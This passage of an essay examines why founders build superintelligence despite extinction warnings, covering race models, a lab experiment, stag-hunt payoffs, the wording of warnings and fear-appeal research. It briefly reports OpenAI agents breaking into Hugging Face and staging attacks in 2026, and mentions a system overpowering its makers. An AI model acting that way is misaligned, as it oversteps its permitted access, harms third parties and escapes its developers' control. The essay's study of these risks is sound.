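Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its own system is, so none of them discounts the danger, but the race still often ends in disaster. Because no team can stay out of the race, the model can explain why teams skimp on safety but not why they exist. It also assumes that extinction is no worse than losing to a hated rival. Musk sometimes wrote about DeepMind as though he nearly believed this, but few people would on reflection.

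*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which reaching AGI can be worse than never reaching it. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and they put more into speed when there are more firms in the race. A firm gains on average from AGI's arrival until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

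Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well take part and hope to win. The economists think this helps explain why AI leaders warn about the technology while investing billions in it. It also gives those leaders a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets a company be careful without falling behind.

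Giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the danger depends on whether the market is above the critical size. In a smaller market, firms spend enough of the extra resources on safety to lower the danger, while in a more crowded one the danger grows. The economists also find that a firm can slow its rivals by committing to caution, if they believe it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment to hold back would speed its rivals up, if they had believed the commitment.

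### Racing for money in the laboratory

These models assume that people calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how real people behave in an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and had them play in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. For instance, when the players chose differently, the one who chose Unsafe got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them.

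Each time a player chose Unsafe, they raised the risk that, if they won, a setback would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players could see their own accumulated risk and their opponent's last move, so they didn't have to interpret an uncertain warning.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference. Players' general taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict who would choose Unsafe either. People did respond to risk when it was low, choosing Unsafe more often in the 10% group than in the other two.

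Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe frequently, even though many of those choices were bad bets. Over a typical nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn about 59 units each. Someone who always chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent would win about 122 but keep it only one time in ten, for an average of about 12.

The opponent's last move predicted people's choices better than the level of risk did. In one analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Being behind also mattered, but less clearly than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of switching to Unsafe by about a quarter, a result that was barely statistically significant. Players who had just chosen Unsafe seemed, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again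 when they were ahead.

The researchers acknowledge that they looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the effect of the opponent's last move was smaller and just missed statistical significance. They also didn't assign that move at random, so it may not have caused the response.

For this question, a more important difference from superintelligence is that the setback hit only the winner. A player who stayed safe and lost kept what they had earned, but extinction would also kill those who lost the race. The experiment therefore couldn't test Tan's cancellation. It does suggest that people who know the odds will take large risks when an opponent does, sometimes larger than their own interest justifies. So rivalry itself may make people discount a danger, even if neither the prize nor the wording of a warning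 does.

### The selfish case for stopping

Someone who fears the catastrophe and acts only in her own interest has another option, which is to stop if the rival stops too. The table gives the founder's expected value when both teams have a 0.6 chance of alignment, a catastrophe still costs 1,000, and each team is equally likely to finish first if both build:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
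| Founder stops | 0 | −370 |
| Founder builds | −340 | −355 |

A builder does slightly better by building if her rival builds, but far better by stopping if he stops. This makes their race a "stag hunt", named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt that the other will help. People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Here both builders want to stop, and they will if they trust each other to do the same.

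*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out when the game changes from one kind to the other. That depends on whether a player would want to build with no competitor, so the break-even formula again gives the threshold. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause holds once the risk passes 10%. How much a player would hate losing to the rival doesn't affect that threshold.

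The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI isn't like nuclear weapons because building it and firing it are the same act. A country that loses the race can't retaliate, so he thought a pause could hold only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". On the post's figures, that threshold is too high, since 10% can be enough. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a treaty, and the post concedes that checking compliance is the hard part.

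Discounting matters again if hope has raised both founders' estimates from 0.6 to 0.95. Building alone would then look worth +45, and each would do it even if certain that the other had stopped. At 0.6 they are trapped in a race both would like to end, and an inspector could get them out, but at 0.95 they wouldn't want one.

Several papers make the same case for governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of those who want America to race, and argues that the stronger the reason to race, the more dangerous the race would be. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But then China would have good reason to attack or sabotage the project before it finished, and a system able to overpower any army could overpower its makers too. The paper adds that such an advantage probably requires very rapid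 progress, which is when developers would be most likely to lose control.

They conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They argue that inspectors could check an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. Inspectors would tell states whether anyone is racing. This differs from the information that raises the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams already in a race learn how far ahead or behind they are.

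*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be for states to choose a moratorium. Each of two states either pauses, with no risk, or races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, each will pause as long as the other does. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each should pause even if the other races. If the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

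The second threshold is surprising, because the founder in the table above should never stop alone. In this model, however, a state that pauses can still win. When an evenly matched opponent races, the pausing state finishes first about 18% of the time, and its system is then perfectly safe. Pausing in this sense is more like building slowly and carefully than like the moratorium in the paper's title, and it makes unilateral restraint look better than it would if the state stopped building altogether. The first threshold is more persuasive, and anyone who thinks that extinction is at least twice as bad as victory is good has passed it. Even so, the paper grants that there currently seems to be limited room for a pause, since governments' choices depend on how bad they *believe* a catastrophe would be.

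States also differ from founders in how long they can wait. A comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that for an individual, getting superintelligence soon could decide whether they die of old age or live more or less forever. Someone who thinks like that values the prize so highly that even a large risk may not justify a pause, as in Bostrom's calculation about people now alive. That person would keep racing after the rival stopped, even with an honest estimate of the danger.

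A pause also fails if only one side fears the catastrophe. If Musk believed that Larry Page didn't mind AI replacing humanity, he had little reason to think Google would ever agree to stop.

But fears about rivals can be wrong, as Rotblat's was. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many American politicians and executives talk as if it were. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so a country can create the opponent it feared. A builder in that position may have understood the warning about AI but misjudged the competition.

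### Telling the explanations apart

A single confident founder looks much the same on all three accounts. They make different predictions about groups of readers, and about what builders do when circumstances change:

| Observation | Discounting because of the prize | Selection | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of alignment among everyone who read the warning | Too high | About right | About right |
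| Builders' estimates before they began, compared with those of equally informed people who stayed out | Higher | Higher | About the same |
| Effect on a reader's estimate of describing a bigger prize | Rises | None | None |
| What a builder does if the main rival verifiably stops | Keeps building | Keeps building | Stops or slows down |

The first two comparisons need estimates from people who never built anything, and hardly anyone wrote theirs down. The estimates founders give today are a poor substitute because they come after the decision to build.

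The order in which the companies appeared gives some evidence of why they were started. DeepMind's founders began in 2010, when no large company was publicly trying to build AGI, so fear of a rival is a poor explanation for them. Selection is a better one, since Yudkowsky's circle had been discussing the danger for years by then, and only a few of the people who heard about it started a company. By 2015 OpenAI's founders had a rival to fear, and they often wrote about it. An unusually hopeful reader of the warnings may have started the first lab, and fear of rivals may have led people to start the next ones. Discounting the danger could have contributed at either stage, but this history can be explained without it.

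The last row gives the clearest test, which no one has yet run. If governments arranged the kind of joint, verified slowdown that Anthropic has described, a company that had been building only out of fear should accept it. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because it might mean that the company believes its own odds are good or just that it distrusts the inspectors.

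## Whether a different wording would change the response

If the words "if aligned" encouraged people to build superintelligence, a warning worded differently should encourage fewer of them. Yudkowsky tried one alternative in a 2023 article that demanded a shutdown, and another in 2025, when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title applies the "if" to building superintelligence instead of aligning it. The third alternative is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, released in October 2025.

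### Shut it down

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's article responding to an open letter that called on AI labs to pause for six months. He thought this was too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs and a limit on computing power that would fall over the years. He also wanted governments to be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter" in a country outside the agreement.

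He leaves the prize out almost entirely. He calls superintelligence a technology "which can have no true owner", which gives readers no reason to ask which company or country will win. He hints at the prize only when he says he might exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and he would drop even that exemption if it complicated the ban.

Yudkowsky's wording still contains a condition. He expects everyone to die if someone builds a superhuman AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". He thinks people could in principle survive building one, given careful preparation and new scientific insights, but that reaching that point could easily take 30 years or more. Alignment is still a task under this wording, but others must finish it before anyone may build.

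He also explains why he wrote so bluntly. Friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first hear of the extinction risk, they respond, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He found this saner than anything he had heard in 20 years of talking to the industry. If his friends were right, the audience may matter more than the wording, because outsiders and insiders heard about the same danger and drew opposite conclusions. But the evidence is second-hand, and he doesn't report what words his friends used.

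Plain wording didn't prevent misreading either. Yudkowsky wrote that countries should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop dangerous training runs, by which he meant the risk that the other side might retaliate. Two days later he had to add a note denying that he had proposed nuclear first strikes.

### If anyone builds it

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions no benefit from building superintelligence and only one outcome, so a reader can't answer "then I'll align it" without rejecting the title's claim.

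The book's title leaves out a condition that its text includes. In a sentence quoted by Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. *Book Review*, on LessWrong, rewrites the title with the missing words in brackets. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all, Soares began his answer with "If we build it using anything remotely like modern methods". A founder who believes she has a better method can therefore accept the book's central claim and keep building.

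*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, tries to close that gap by insisting on an order of events. It says that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable, but that people are nowhere close to solving it and can't reliably tell when they have. It proposes shutting down the AI companies first. Its favorite next step is to use biotechnology to make some researchers modestly more intelligent than Einstein, then give them years or decades to work on alignment. It says this plan can't run alongside AI development, because even these researchers would probably fail under the pressure of a race. In the 2000s, by contrast, Yudkowsky hoped to win such a race with a small team.

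Some readers leave out the new condition about current techniques. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says the authors believe superintelligent machines will "inevitably" kill everyone, which makes the authors sound more certain than they are. Summaries of Bostrom's book also left out a condition, "if aligned", and made winning sound more certain than he had.

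Yudkowsky accepted that the title might put people off. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that someone "just has to say what's actually happening and then see how the world responds". He defended the blunter wording as honest and did not claim to know that it would work better.

### Not until it is safe

The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

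The Statement attaches the promised benefits to AI tools instead of superintelligence. A note published with it begins with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI *tools* may bring, then lists superintelligence among the dangers. A reader who wants to cure diseases can work on tools and support the ban. Tegmark takes much the same position in *The Hopium Wars*.

Under the Statement's wording, "if aligned" becomes a requirement, and the builder doesn't get to judge whether anyone has met it. A founder who was 95% sure of success would still have to wait until other scientists shared that confidence. The demand for public support also addresses Häggström's complaint about consent. The Statement doesn't specify how to measure scientific consensus, so a determined founder could argue that one already exists.

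A signatory writing in Asia Times contrasts the ban with the temporary pause requested in the 2023 letter, and says superintelligence has become a concrete engineering goal for the coming decade. None of these explanations mentions founders who had discounted the condition. The writers changed their wording because they thought the danger was closer or that earlier warnings had been too mild.

### What frightening messages do

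Health researchers have studied a similar problem since the 1950s. A frightening message about smoking or disease can make people change their habits, but it can also make them stop listening. *Appeal to fear in health care* discusses 1953 work by Janis and Feshbach on the second reaction, in which anxious people may avoid thinking about the topic, turn on the person who raised it, or deny that the threat matters.

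The survey of theories in *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* includes communication researcher Kim Witte's model of when each reaction occurs. People first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it worries them, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. If they feel threatened but helpless, they try to control their fear instead, often by denying the threat.

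*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a debate about frightening messages. Opponents think these messages mostly trigger defensive reactions, while supporters think they improve attitudes, intentions and behavior. The best-known evidence for the supporters is a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues. They found that fear appeals generally work, work better when the message also tells people what they can do, and did not backfire under any identifiable circumstances.

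Changing people's behavior seems to be harder than frightening them. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments with a total of 3,044 participants. Threatening messages about driving made people much more afraid (a correlation of 0.64) but had no significant effect on how they drove in laboratory tests. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found favorable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and in it a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

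Suppose a talented engineer reads that an aligned superintelligence would bring everything and a misaligned one would kill everyone. The threat could hardly be more severe, and it includes the engineer. The sentence also names alignment as what would remove the threat, and the engineer has some of the skills for it. On Witte's model, we would expect the engineer to act, most obviously by helping to build an aligned AI. The engineer need not overestimate the chance of success, because it can be sensible to try something that will probably fail if the alternative looks worse. So the wording could recruit builders without making any of them discount the danger.

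"Shut it all down" gives the same engineer much less to do, because no engineer can order a worldwide shutdown, even if one might work. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that many researchers expect a catastrophe and keep going because others would continue without them. The model predicts that such people will look for reasons to stop worrying unless the message also offers something they can do, such as refusing a job or signing a statement.

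Health campaigns are an imperfect guide here because they tell people how to protect themselves, and one person's decision rarely changes anyone else's. A developer who considers stopping may worry that a rival will build superintelligence instead.

Health research may also offer an alternative to fear. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about preventing infectious disease were more persuasive when they described the benefits of following the advice than when they described the harm of ignoring it. The usual warning about superintelligence describes the enormous benefits of building it, even when the writer advises waiting. A writer who wants people to wait would do better to describe what they gain by waiting, and the note on AI tools in the Statement does some of this.

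### Experiments on AI warnings

Researchers have tested warnings about AI on thousands of people, but mostly to compare one danger with another. None of the experiments described here compared different wordings of "if aligned".

The largest experiments are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence, some read about present harms such as bias, some read about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People still worried more about the present harms. No group read about the benefits and the threat to humanity together,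 so the experiments can't show whether mentioning the benefits weakens the warning.

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. The researchers think a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may grab people's attention and then make them dismiss it, because people defend themselves against reminders of death. Their test doesn't show this, because it only ranks messages against one another, and even the lowest-ranked one might persuade people.

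Trippenbach and colleagues add in a footnote that people in AI safety were themselves "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and that they must be unusual if such warnings don't move most of the public. Founders are even more unusual, so a message that bores most of the public could still inspire the few people able to start a lab.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the public. In July and August 2026, groups of conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show their reactions to messages as they heard them. The messages worked best when they began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with catastrophe.

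The closest thing to a test of the book's argument was a survey at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after Soares gave a short talk on the book and answered Kestin's counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the shift, because people chose from seven ranges, so a few changes near the middle could move the median by 20 points. The average rose by only 6 points, and 54 people didn't change their answer.

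The less people had heard about the danger before, the more likely they were to raise their estimates. Nine of the 15 who had heard a little raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This counts somewhat against the idea that people dismiss a flat warning, though the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried. The study also had no control group, and Soares, the speaker, co-authored it.

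Severin Field tested people closer to the builders in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds academics and 16% in industry, and randomly gave each person one of four short readings. These came from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay on dangerous technologies, and a news article that didn't mention extinction. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but no reading had a clear effect. One participant complained that a reading dramatized events and gave no evidence.

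That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to change builders' minds with better wording, but the study was small. Only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each. About 18 people in the whole sample came from industry, so four or five of them got each reading. Neither Field nor any of the other researchers reported results for founders or investors as a group.

Messages about an AI race have had mixed results. In a 2019 experiment reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about competition with China hardly changed Americans' views. The exception was a message about the risks of an arms race, which led to a 27% reduction in agreement that the US should invest more in military AI. More recently, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reported on 42 volunteers, about half of whom were given a scenario of a US-China crisis over AI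 before being asked how likely the two countries were to cooperate. The scenario may have raised their estimates, but the sample is tiny and came from a LessWrong chat group.

The public may not need much persuading. In poll results that Greg Colbourn, a forum user, quoted in a comment on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% wanted developers to hold back superhuman AI until it met a standard of proof, and 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a survey of 1,741 American voters in February 2026, found that they preferred safety rules even if the country might lose its lead. But a few builders can start a race whatever most people think.

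### Objections to rewording

A writer who thinks that aligned superintelligence would be wonderful may be misleading readers by leaving that out. This applies to MIRI's leaders, who have said that never building AGI would be a catastrophe. A reader who learned this after reading a warning that mentioned only death could reasonably feel deceived, and might trust the rest of the warning less. Yudkowsky applied the same principle to the drawbacks of his own proposal when he argued, in an addendum to the TIME article, that people who call for laws and treaties should admit that these ultimately rest on force. The Statement shows that a writer can mention benefits without offering them as a reward for building superintelligence.

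Flat warnings also give opponents an easy reply. Reason's reviewer calls the book "an extreme proposal" that lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that the book's title leads one to expect a book full of evidence, and they reject its case. Their response is relevant here because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. So at least three founders have read the one-sided version and kept building because they didn't believe it. They can hardly have been distracted by a prize, since the title doesn't mention one.

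Readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a discussion of the TIME article on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagreed about whether the article would alienate people. One reader sent the article to four friends outside the field. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI down drastically, and another agreed that AI needed safeguards but found the article overwrought. Another reader, who put the chance of doom below 20%, called the plan "absolutely insane" because bombing Chinese data centers could start a nuclear war. A third argued that extreme demands can increase support for moderate ones. If so, a shutdown message could help even if few people accept it.

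The same discussion includes a small example of how attention can be misdirected. One participant was encouraged that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter, and hoped rich people would now pay for alignment research. Another replied with a headline from the previous month about Amazon's partnership with a startup to build a ChatGPT rival.

Competition has continued since the blunter warnings appeared. Zuckerberg, for example, announced that he was pursuing AGI ten months after the TIME article. That doesn't show that the new wording failed, because ChatGPT had already revealed how much money was at stake. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a related point about the charge that talk of extinction attracts investment, which is that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation because it could have caused both the investment and the alarm.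 Similarly, the slowdowns of 2026 don't show that the new wording worked, because they followed attacks by OpenAI's own agents.

### A test with engineers and founders

Researchers could test the wording directly. They would write one page about superintelligence, its benefits and its dangers, and change only the passage about alignment:

| Reading | Passage |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A superintelligence may or may not turn out to be aligned, and nobody can be sure beforehand. |
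| Task | Someone would have to align a superintelligence, and that work falls to the people who develop it. |
| Requirement | Nobody should build a superintelligence until independent scientists have shown that it would be aligned. |

The task version must not suggest that the work is going well. If it did, a higher estimate would be a sensible response to new evidence. The researchers would randomly assign engineers and founders to the three versions. They would also give half of each group a longer description of the benefits, to test whether people give higher estimates when the benefits seem greater.

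Participants would then state the chance that the first superintelligence will be aligned. They would also predict whether it will be aligned, because wishful thinking shows up more reliably in predictions than in probabilities. They would then say whether they would join a lab trying to build it, whether they would support a pause by one company alone, and whether they would support a pause that all the leading companies joined and inspectors could verify.

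The study wouldn't have to be huge. In the earlier example, ten points of undeserved confidence made a bad bet look good. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 98 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two versions. Three versions would take about 300 engineers, or 3,000 invitations at the 10% response rate that Field got. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered survey experiment, plans to recruit 1,500 people. Founders are harder to recruit. With 50 per version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. There are too few founders of leading labs to test, so the study would have to use founders of AI startups instead.

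If the longer description of the benefits raised people's estimates of how likely alignment is, that would be direct evidence that the benefits lead people to discount the condition. If the task version made people more willing to join a lab but did not change their estimates, the wording would be drawing in builders, as Witte's model suggests, without making them overconfident. Answers about support for a pause would be the least informative, because the requirement version strongly implies that people should support one.

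Many engineers have already read a great deal about the danger, so one more page may have little effect on them, just as Soares's talk had little effect on people who knew the subject well. The researchers should therefore include students who are just starting in machine learning, since their position is closer to Legg's when he heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000. They should also check where the participants work a year later, because participants give up nothing by agreeing to join an imaginary lab.
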